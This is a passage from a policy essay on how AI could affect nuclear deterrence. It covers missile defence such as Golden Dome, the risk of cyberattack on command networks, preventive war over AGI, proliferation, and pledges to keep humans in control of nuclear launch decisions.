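| 11 warheads and 11 convincing decoys | 2 | 8% | 2.2 |
| 22 warheads | 2 | 0.7% | 4.5 |
| 44 warheads | 1 | practically zero | 19.8 |

One surviving submarine could carry the number of warheads in the bottom row of the table. Even if a first strike destroyed 99 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the remaining 18 or so would get through, and on average nearly three would.

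Real interceptors might do worse than the table suggests, because the tests have not demonstrated reliable defence against a realistic attack. Grego's 2026 talk on midcourse defence, *The "Golden Dome"*, quotes an American Physical Society panel that expected the system to be reliable over the next 15 years only against "the simplest attacks" by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles.

### Golden Dome

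In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the country against missiles from Russia and China as well as weaker states. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower first aim of stopping attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage should connect existing equipment by 2028, and the second should add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons, by 2035. An official statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) also mentioned accidental, unauthorized and coercive attacks, and described the system as a complement to the nuclear deterrent.

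Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from optimism.

Interceptors in orbit account for about 60 per cent of the CBO's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that all 7,800 could engage only ten missiles at once, which is about $70 billion over 20 years for each of those ten missiles. Even with the ground-based layers, the system might not stop a major attack by Russia or China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Defense One (2026)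 reports that Guetlein told lawmakers the Pentagon would not put the orbital interceptors into production unless it could do so affordably.

By August 2026 twelve contractors had passed the first ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Funding is less certain, although the programme's deputy director says in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that it is already spending the nearly $25 billion Congress provided in 2025. For the next year, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a one-off budget bill and only $398 million through regular funding. Senate appropriators called this a threat to the programme's success, proposed adding $9.4 billion in regular funds and asked for an independent cost estimate.

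Supporters can point to progress since the 1980s, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative pursued a similar idea. In *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, Obering (2026) argues that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable, and recent wars in the Middle East have shown that defences against shorter-range missiles save lives. Launching satellites has become far cheaper.

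A limited shield could even strengthen deterrence. Safeguard, an American system that operated briefly in the mid-1970s, protected missile silos rather than cities. Stopping half the incoming warheads would be a failure for a city defence, but it is useful for silos because the surviving missiles can still retaliate. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack would likewise help the United States meet Waltz's first requirement. But Russian and Chinese planners have to consider that the same interceptors could catch the few missiles they had left after an American first strike.

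### Why orbiting interceptors must number in the thousands

An interceptor in low orbit is over the wrong part of the world most of the time. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated how many it takes to have enough in the right place. If an interceptor flies at speed *v*, the missile burns for time *t*, and the defence needs time *d* to detect the launch and release the interceptor, then the interceptor can reach targets within a distance

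*r* = *v*(*t* − *d*).

The defence needs one interceptor within that distance for every missile in a salvo. For missiles launched close together, the number of orbiting interceptors per missile is therefore roughly

*N* = 4*z*(*R*/*r*)²,

where *R* is the earth's radius and *z* is the share of the hemisphere between the equator and the northernmost launch site. Because *r* is squared, losing a few seconds can be very expensive. The table applies this method to missiles launched from North Korea and interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres per second.

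| Missile's burn time | 45-second delay | 30-second delay | 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 seconds (North Korea's Hwasong-15) | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| 190 seconds (a typical solid-fuel missile) | 330 | 270 | 230 |
| 100 seconds (a hypothetical fast-burning missile) | 2,300 | 1,400 | 960 |

Stopping four fast-burning missiles from a single base would therefore require more than 5,000 interceptors. This estimate favours the defence, since it assumes one shot per missile and interceptors that reach full speed instantly. Stein and colleagues found that defending against missiles from the silo fields in northern China would take several thousand interceptors even under the most favourable assumptions, and tens of thousands under less favourable ones. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the owner would have to replace about a fifth of them every year.

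A rival could defeat the constellation in several ways. It could fire many missiles from one small area, so that only the few interceptors overhead could respond. It could launch cheap unarmed rockets to use up those interceptors before the real attack. Or it could attack the satellites directly. A 1990 study by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended interceptors. However, the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested since are probably much more expensive than the ones in that study.

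### What AI could change

AI could shorten the delay between detecting a missile and releasing interceptors. Cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against a missile that burns for 190 seconds by about a sixth. If the rival replaced that missile with one that burns for 100 seconds, the number needed would rise fivefold, though the new missile would take years to build and would probably have to carry a lighter load. A 15-second delay also leaves practically no time for a human decision, and Stein and colleagues warn that the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

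The largest gain would come from telling warheads and decoys apart. Software can combine radar, infrared and other data to look for small differences in how objects move or cool, and Pimpale thinks lasers could help by probing doubtful objects. If these improvements raised each interceptor's chance of success from 55 to 80 per cent, four interceptors per warhead would have a 98 per cent chance of stopping all 11 warheads. With six per warhead, 600 interceptors would have a better than 99 per cent chance of stopping all of a hundred warheads. If each interceptor cost a few million dollars, as Pimpale expects, the United States could easily afford 600.

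This is the best argument that AI could make retaliation bearable, but it depends heavily on each interceptor's chance of missing being independent of the others'. If there is a 2 per cent chance that an unfamiliar decoy would fool every interceptor, buying more interceptors can't reduce the risk below 2 per cent. That is twice the risk the cautious attacker in the earlier example would accept. To find out how good the software is, engineers would have to test it against the rival's real decoys, which the rival has good reason to hide.

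Pimpale's cost estimates are also more convincing for design than for construction. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, but each one now sits in its own silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. If every interceptor still needed a silo at that price, the combined cost would fall by about three-quarters instead of 96 per cent. Pimpale suggests housing several interceptors together to spread the cost.

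Pimpale forecasts that 100,000 orbiting interceptors could cost roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Stein and colleagues use a much heavier design, in which the part that strikes the missile weighs 95 kilograms with its fuel, before adding a booster and a satellite to carry it. Launching that part alone would cost $400,000 at the 2026 commercial price of about $4,200 a kilogram. Besides cheap office work, Pimpale's price requires much lighter interceptors or cheaper rockets, which AI might help engineers design.

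Manufacturing is another constraint. Pimpale calls mass production the main technical uncertainty and allows three to five years for building a defence. The agency's recent record suggests why. Congress gave it extra money in the 2021 fiscal year for six new booster rockets, and by April 2026 it had received three. A more capable interceptor that carries several kill vehicles will not enter service until 2030, mainly because contractors have had trouble producing its solid rocket motors. The agency plans to launch two prototype satellites for distinguishing warheads from decoys in 2029. AI could improve the software for these systems within months, but the rockets and sensors would still have to be built.

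### Weapons that avoid the shield

Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can supposedly travel thousands of miles and explode off an enemy's coast. Missile-warning satellites could not detect its launch from a submarine or the seabed, and space-based interceptors could not reach it. It is slow compared with a missile, but speed matters little for retaliation if the weapon has already survived a first strike.

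Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of Russia's weapons for this purpose. Its performance is unconfirmed, it threatens only coastal cities, and a first strike might destroy the few submarines that carry it. Methods for finding missile submarines could also help an attacker find the drone. Poseidon is therefore a better safeguard against missile defence than against a disarming strike.

Russia also has airborne options for evading missile defence. Glide vehicles manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, so their paths can't be predicted the way a ballistic warhead's can. But they are so heavy that Russia's new Sarmat missile can carry only three, compared with 16 ordinary warheads. Sarmat may also be able to reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding most American radars, which face north. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile under development, would have practically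 unlimited range.

Winter-Levy added that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory before a war, as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia. The devices would be very hard to intercept, but they would be live weapons hidden abroad with little protection against theft or discovery. The state would keep its ability to inflict unacceptable damage but would clearly be less able to meet Waltz's requirement of safe custody.

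### Silencing the command network

An attacker could also try to prevent retaliation by disrupting the network that carries the order. The American system has more than 150 components, including satellites that watch for launches, radars, command posts and radio links. A physical attack could destroy some of them, but bunkers 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit, so locating them more precisely would not help. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker disrupt the network, and the hardest to assess.

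A cyberattack that delayed a decision on retaliation by a few minutes, without silencing the whole network, might give incoming missiles time to destroy silos or give searchers time to find more launchers. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright but might use flaws found by AI to confuse its operators or make them doubt what they see.

AI became much better at cyberattacks in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that it was less clear whether the model had made a practical difference in finding flaws. In October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind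 the best closed ones in cybersecurity. That is about twice the 93-day lag that Raschka measured on general tests, so a state that depends on open models may be further behind in cyber operations than overall comparisons suggest.

These results come from ordinary software. Nuclear networks are probably among a state's best protected. They use separate channels, different software and, in some places, no digital equipment. Outsiders also know little about how they work.

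Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws, with the advantage of having the full designs. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Nobody knows yet whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. A defender gains only if it repairs the flaws it finds, and a military that has to recertify critical equipment after every change may make repairs slowly.

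Better hacking also threatens the attacker's own shield. The American missile defence network already links sensors and weapons that were not designed to work together, and Golden Dome would extend this to orbit. Officials say Golden Dome's command system has passed several tests, but they have released few details. If every layer depends on the same command software, one fault or intrusion could disable all of them, so the layers would not provide the independent chances of interception assumed in calculations of the shield's effectiveness.

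The attacker could not rehearse safely on the live network, and it would probably also need to keep its access for a long time before the strike. During that time, the defender might discover the intrusion and send more submarines to sea, or accidentally remove the attacker's access during a routine repair without the attacker noticing. In either case, an attacker that had been confident of success could soon be wrong.

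Suppose a first strike and missile defences leave a 10 per cent chance that a surviving weapon could hit the attacker if its crew received an order. If the attacker is 80 per cent sure it can block the order, the risk falls to 2 per cent, which is still twice the risk that would deter the cautious attacker. This calculation also assumes that a crew will not fire without an order.

### Orders that survive the government

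Even by destroying London and every British transmitter, an attacker could not be sure of preventing retaliation from a British missile submarine at sea. Each submarine carries a letter of last resort from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order him to retaliate, but nobody outside a very small circle knows what orders it contains.

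The letter fits Waltz's theory well because he thought even a small chance of retaliation was enough for deterrence. If an attacker believes that one submarine will survive and that there is a 10 per cent chance its letter orders a launch, the risk is ten times what the cautious attacker would accept.

The Soviet Union built a more elaborate fallback called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. The system was meant to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. Public accounts differ on how much of this it could do without human officers.

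Both fallbacks help a state meet Waltz's first requirement, because destroying the government or its communications no longer protects the attacker from retaliation. They can also help with his second. A government that knows its forces will retaliate even if it is destroyed has less reason to launch on warning, so it can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

The drawback is weaker control. A letter of last resort is useful only if a submarine's crew can fire without further help from London, so London cannot physically stop them if they are mistaken. Perimeter raises the same problem, with machines replacing some of the people. In each case, people or machines must infer from limited evidence, such as unanswered messages, that the government is gone. Saddam Hussein's officers might have drawn the same conclusion when they lost contact with Baghdad in 1991.

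Cyberattack makes this inference more dangerous because it can cause the silence without a nuclear attack. An intruder who wanted only to delay a launch might set off the procedure for launching without orders. This risk should discourage rivals who understand it from tampering with command networks, but it would not prevent a software fault or deter an intruder who did not realize what the network controlled.

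A state gives up less control when its fallback can wait longer. A submarine commander has nothing to gain by hurrying, since the boat is hidden and can listen for days for radio broadcasts or messages from allies. Sagan would call this loosely coupled. An automatic system that protects silos has to act before more warheads arrive, when the evidence is poorest. A state with secure submarines can therefore protect itself against decapitation while giving up only a modest amount of control. If a rival's AI made the submarines easier to find, their commanders would also lose the time that makes this arrangement tolerable.

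## Would states still be able to calculate simply, and would they wait?

Waltz assumed that leaders need little more than a rough count of deliverable warheads, that conditions change slowly enough for governments to learn, and that nuclear states have little reason to start preventive wars. These assumptions were easier to accept when military power consisted mostly of large objects that took years to build. But if a rival improved only the software that interprets its sensor data, its sensors could look the same as before, and a navy might not know that its submarines had become easier to find.

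### Counting warheads

Leaders can still count most of the hardware, though less precisely since New START expired. It is harder to estimate how many warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets. Suppose a state has 200 mobile missiles with one warhead each, and a rival can destroy every launcher it finds. If the rival's software finds half of the launchers, 100 missiles survive; if it finds 95 per cent, ten survive; and if it finds 99.5 per cent, one survives. Satellite pictures and official figures would look the same in each case.

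In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that outsiders find AI hard to assess because developers' progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters, which can't be counted like missiles. She suggests tracking computing hardware and electricity use. That would show roughly how much AI a country can run, but not whether its navy uses it to analyse sonar recordings.

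Governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and the tests that measure its abilities are imprecise. They warn that two states might go to war, each expecting to win, perhaps because one did not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

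Waltz's man in the street could still see what one warhead would do to a city, but he could not tell whether any warheads would get through, and his government might not know either. Waltz thought this uncertainty mattered little because even a small chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack.

### Secrecy restrains attackers too

The attacker also has reasons to be unsure. If it had a 99.5 per cent chance of detecting each of the 200 launchers, independently of the others, it would have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one. To cut that risk to 1 per cent, it would need a detection rate of about 99.995 per cent. It could hardly tell the two rates apart in peacetime, since confirming the higher one with 95 per cent confidence would take about 60,000 correct results in a row.

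James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks cyberattacks could add to this caution. A commander whose equipment failed would not know whether an enemy had tampered with it or it had simply broken, so any complicated operation would look riskier. Fearon suggests this could make peace slightly more likely if both sides were about equally exposed to such attacks. The Modern War Institute article also allows that lasting uncertainty about the nuclear balance could weaken the incentive to strike first, though it could also encourage arms races and more aggressive spying.

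But secrecy does not affect both sides equally. An attacker knows more about its own software than its victim does. When the US Navy tapped the Soviet undersea cable, the Soviet Union was in danger and did not know it. A state benefits from its own secrets, such as which of its launchers are decoys. But a rival's secret breakthrough is more dangerous than a known one, because the state does not know to take precautions against it.

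### The speed of change

Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread gradually so that governments could learn to live with them. Kreps argues almost the reverse about AI. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

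On this view, faster progress would be safer as long as governments could observe it. Kreps assumes a moderate amount of openness, including published test results, but admits that a state could lose by disclosing more than its rival. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that faster progress may instead make developers more secretive. In the same collection, Miles Brundage considers speed dangerous in itself because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

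For nuclear forces, the important interval is between one side's use of a new capability and the other side's response. Suppose an intelligence agency takes six months to put better launcher-hunting software into use. If its rival notices six months after that, and needs another year to build decoys and change its crews' routines, the agency has an advantage for 18 months. If the rival had known about the software and begun responding when the agency started that work, the advantage would have lasted six months.

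RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country an absolute advantage. That would give governments something like the gradual change Waltz wanted. Uneven progress could still be dangerous if AI improved early at finding launchers or breaking into command networks.

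### What waiting costs

Waltz's argument that uncertainty deters attackers is strongest when not attacking is safe. But a government that expects its position to get worse has to compare the risk of attacking with the risk of waiting.

The earlier formula covered a government that expected to lose *S* by doing nothing. If the danger lies in a rival's future AI, the loss is uncertain. Let *q* be the chance the government gives to the rival eventually disarming or subjugating it. The expected cost of waiting is then *D* = *qS*. *G* is again the gain from a successful attack and *L* the loss from retaliation. With *D* in place of *S*, attacking pays when the risk of retaliation, *p*, meets the condition

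*p* < (*G* + *D*) / (*G* + *L*).

The table uses the earlier values of 1 for *G* and 99 for *L*, and sets *S* at 90.

| Believed chance of disaster if the government waits (*q*) | Expected cost of waiting (*D*) | Highest risk of retaliation at which attacking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 45 | 46% |

The weapons are the same in every row. A government that believes there is a one in ten chance of disaster will accept ten times as much risk as one that sees no danger, even if its belief is wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also wrote for the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is.

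The tolerable risk falls again if an attack would only delay the rival, as Israel's attack on Osirak did, or if the government can protect itself in the meantime. If an attack removed only a third of the expected loss from waiting, the 10 per cent in the table would fall to 4 per cent. Suppose instead that the government can spend 1 on dispersing its forces to reduce the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The total expected loss from waiting is then 1.9, and attacking is better only if the risk of retaliation is below 2.9 per cent. Fear of a rival's AI is therefore most likely to lead to war when a government thinks that it has no defence and that an attack would end the threat permanently.

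### Who would be tempted

A lagging power that fears being disarmed has the most to lose by waiting, but it is also in a poor position to attack. Russia could not expect to destroy America's submarines at sea, so retaliation would be close to certain. Even a government willing to accept a 46 per cent risk of retaliation should not attack if the actual risk is 98 per cent.

A leader that fears its lead will close has, by contrast, a better chance of escaping retaliation but less reason to risk an attack. If its rival caught up, the leader would return to the mutual vulnerability that it already lives with. It would have much more to fear if it expected the rival to overtake it. Goldstein and Salib think that a country with AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals acquired AGI too.

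This comparison fits Burdette and Demelash's view in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. According to a related RAND paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect those gains to come quickly and last.

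The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, even though some officers and civilians urged preventive war. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and did not want to be the aggressors in another war. An AI monopoly might be more tempting to use if it let the leading state disarm its rival with far fewer deaths, as Pimpale expects.

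Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a first strike in peacetime. He worries more about mutual fear in a severe crisis, which could within hours make leaders think disaster more likely. Each government might then put its forces on alert, see the other do the same, and become more afraid. Secure forces make this fear less dangerous. With the values in the table, a government certain of disaster would risk a first strike if the chance of retaliation were 91 per cent or less. It would still do better to wait if that chance were 98 per cent, but the same fear could start a war if AI had cut it to 50 per cent.

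### Steps short of war

Governments can respond to a future danger in less drastic ways than attacking a nuclear power. Pimpale expects that if states believed AI would weaken deterrence, they would enlarge their arsenals, shorten decision times, rely more on launch on warning and challenge one another's satellites. This could begin before anyone had built the AI systems they feared.

Russia has already reacted to missile defence in this way. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American defences, and about the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, appear to have contributed to weapons such as the Poseidon drone. The American system is still small, so Russia was preparing for what it might become.

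Some of these precautions fit Waltz's requirements better than others. A larger arsenal can help some weapons survive, but it may frighten a rival into building more. Launch on warning breaks his rule that survival must not depend on firing early. Winter-Levy expects that some governments might let lower-level commanders decide when to fire, which puts control of the weapons at risk. Goldstein and Salib imagine an automatic system that would fire unless leaders cancelled the launch at regular intervals. It would still fire if an attacker killed the leaders, but an ordinary communications failure might also set it off.

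A lagging power could also try to slow the AI that threatens it. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the center's Jacob Stokes urged the US government to study ways to stop China from reaching AGI first, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. He called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but neither country has nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

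In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project, first covertly, for example by cyberattack, and as a last resort by physical attack. They compare this with mutual assured destruction and say they are describing a form of deterrence, not calling for attacks.

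One important weakness in the comparison is that nuclear deterrence lets each side wait until the other has attacked, whereas this arrangement requires a state to act first, on evidence about a rival's research. According to the 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the arrangement's stability depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's projects and is sufficiently able to sabotage them. Mazarr doubts both. He sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, and thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became hard to sabotage covertly, the arrangement would depend solely on threats of missile attack.

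Mazarr would instead have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their own projects and societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience is closer to Waltz's idea of security, since a government that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. Promises would help less, because neither side could easily verify them.

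For now, fear of a sudden AI breakthrough does not seem to be driving the American or Chinese government towards war. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best models. Karl Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans make the breakthrough first and then copy them. If so, sabotaging American research would destroy what China hoped to copy.

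This calm could end if one country's AI visibly began to improve itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues think another government might then risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba. They also worry that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could turn into a war over AI without either side having decided on a preventive attack.

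### Three great nuclear powers

The United States, Russia and China cannot all have as many weapons as the other two combined. If their forces are *a*, *b* and *c*, the first two states can both meet this standard only if

*a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c*,

which is impossible unless *c* is zero. Any attempt to reach it would therefore produce an endless arms race. Waltz's standard avoids the problem, because each state needs only enough surviving weapons to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker. All three can meet that standard together if their weapons are hard to find.

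AI could weaken this solution by making survival depend on what rivals build. A build-up would also be difficult to direct at one rival alone. Low-orbit satellites that watched Chinese launchers would also pass over Russia, and orbiting interceptors meant for Chinese missiles could threaten Russian ones. Russia, which has almost no frontier AI industry, might then adopt riskier procedures because of a competition mainly between other states.

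A third power can also discourage an attack. If the United States fired two warheads at each of 300 Chinese targets, it would use 600 of its 1,770 deployed warheads and still face an intact Russian force. There is some historical support for this. In the early 1960s Moscow refused to join or accept an American attack on China's nuclear sites, and according to Sagan, fear of Soviet retaliation was a key reason Washington dropped the idea.

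Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that realists cannot simply assume the Cold War peace would hold among several nuclear powers, because they themselves believe that systems with many great powers are more prone to war than those with two, especially when power is unevenly divided. Cimbala also disputes Waltz's claim that allies could not drag the superpowers into danger, citing the crisis that Israel and Egypt caused in 1973.

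A large AI gap would make a three-way system more uneven and harder to judge. Going from two rivals to three raises the number of assessments they must make of each other from two to six, and each state must also guess whether the other two would cooperate. China, for example, might share its AI with Russia or withhold it to preserve its advantage. Waltz's nuclear argument still holds only if each government remains confident that its weapons would get through whatever the other two did.

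### Would more states want nuclear weapons?

A state that had fallen behind in AI might want a bomb for the same reason as North Korea, whose weapons help to deter far richer enemies. Fearon argues that a state like North Korea would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

AI could leave many more countries with weak conventional forces. A state that could not match its neighbour's drones or targeting software might see nuclear weapons as the cheapest way to protect its territory, as Waltz thought Pakistan would. US allies could have a similar motive if China took the lead, because they might doubt that America could still protect them.

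A state's motive to build nuclear weapons would be strongest when a rival's AI was good enough to win a conventional war but too weak to find and destroy a small arsenal. If the rival could do both, a few warheads would offer little safety and might attract an attack. Better intelligence would also make a secret weapons programme easier to discover in the years before it produced a bomb, when a preventive attack is most likely. A government would have to begin before it knew whether the weapons would still protect it once they were ready.

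Waltz might welcome a few new nuclear states if they acquired weapons slowly and could protect them. AI would make both conditions harder to meet. A single breakthrough could frighten many governments, and several might start nuclear programmes at once. Each would begin with a small force, and its rivals might get better at finding that force faster than it got better at hiding it. To protect their warheads from attack, the new states might spread them among more people and places before learning to guard them. Waltz could still cite North Korea's survival, but none of its enemies has yet had a decisive lead in AI.

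Existing nuclear states could respond faster, because they already have the factories, material and trained crews. The Modern War Institute article discusses South Korea, which already plans to attack North Korean missiles with conventional weapons and might obtain much better AI for tracking them. North Korea would then have good reason to build more launchers and warheads. Waltz expected small nuclear powers to stop once they had enough, but a state cannot settle on a number if it does not know how many of its weapons a rival will be able to find after the next software update.

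## Would AI in nuclear command repair or repeat organizational failure?

A state that cannot tell how many of its weapons a rival could find may build more of them. Preparing to fire earlier is a faster and cheaper response, and software that processes sensor data in seconds makes it seem practical. But preparing to fire earlier makes it harder to meet two of Waltz's requirements, that a force's survival not depend on firing early and that its weapons be safe from accidental and unauthorized use.

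Sagan found that military organizations broke safety rules, overlooked dangers in their own procedures and hid their mistakes. AI might help, because software does not get tired, seek promotion or defend a service's budget. But it might also reproduce the same failures in a form officers find harder to recognize.

### Six jobs for software

The phrase "AI in nuclear command" covers several jobs that carry different risks.

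| Role | What the software would do | A dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detect missile launches in satellite and radar data | Reporting an attack that is not happening, or missing a real one |
| Analysis | Judge what a rival's movements and messages mean | Mistaking an exercise for preparations to attack |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets and draft strike options | Leaving out limited or non-nuclear options |
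| Advice | Recommend a response during a crisis | Urging escalation when waiting was safer |
| Transmission | Route orders and confirm that they are genuine | Losing a valid order or accepting a false one |
| Decision | Order a launch without a person | Starting a nuclear war |

Public debate concentrates on the last row, but errors in the rows above it could also start a war. A president could personally order retaliation against an attack that is not happening, and that would still satisfy every promise to leave the decision to humans. Kimball also worries about planning, because commanders under pressure might choose from an algorithm's list of options and overlook better ideas that are not on it. This danger predates AI, since presidents already depend on military planners for their options.

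Outsiders know little about which of these jobs AI already does, though Kristensen and Korda assume it mostly does support work. The Soviet Perimeter system is the closest known approach to automating the decision to launch.

A government might want to automate the decision for reasons other than speed. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible, because an enemy has less reason to hope that somebody will hold back. Waltz's theory gives a state little reason to accept the risk of automation, since in his view retaliation can deter without being certain.

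### Promises of human control

In its defence authorization act for the 2025 fiscal year, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The same provision covers nuclear safeguards and the checks that confirm an order is genuine, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The provision limits the use of AI in the command system but does not ban it. Its title includes the phrase "sense of Congress", which Congress normally uses for opinions rather than commands.

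The Trump administration made a broader promise in a May 2026 report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis. However, an officer can be present at both stages and still rely almost entirely on software.

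China and the United States have made narrower joint statements. On 16 November 2024 they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which covers only the last row of the table. Two years later, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports it, covers more decisions but requires less human control, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. At an earlier summit in September, the two leaders also agreed to create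 a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could be useful if it lets one side ask the other about a suspected malfunction.

The nuclear powers have been less willing to let other countries define their obligations. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), that demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, not just the launch decision. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would maintain that control. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani,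 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

Britain and France therefore voted against a text that cites their own pledge to maintain human control. The United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* presents the American vote on the nuclear resolution as part of the same outlook. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

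Even a detailed agreement would be difficult to verify, because the satellites used to count silos cannot show whether an officer is weighing the evidence or just approving what appears on the screen. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check them. The auditors would have to examine how people work with the software as well as the software itself.

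### How much an alarm is worth

The case for AI is strongest in warning. Software can compare each new signal with every launch, test and sensor fault on record, and it doesn't get tired. If it also tracked the source of each signal, it might have shown that the missile that seemed to be heading for Tampa in 1962 came from a test tape. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat who fears the effects of AI on nuclear crises, still accepts that it could identify threats more accurately (Karim 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

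Accuracy alone does not make a warning trustworthy, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, and that a warning system detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 quiet days. If *a* is the chance of an attack and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*),

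or about 9 per cent. In a million such days there would be about 100 attacks and 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real.

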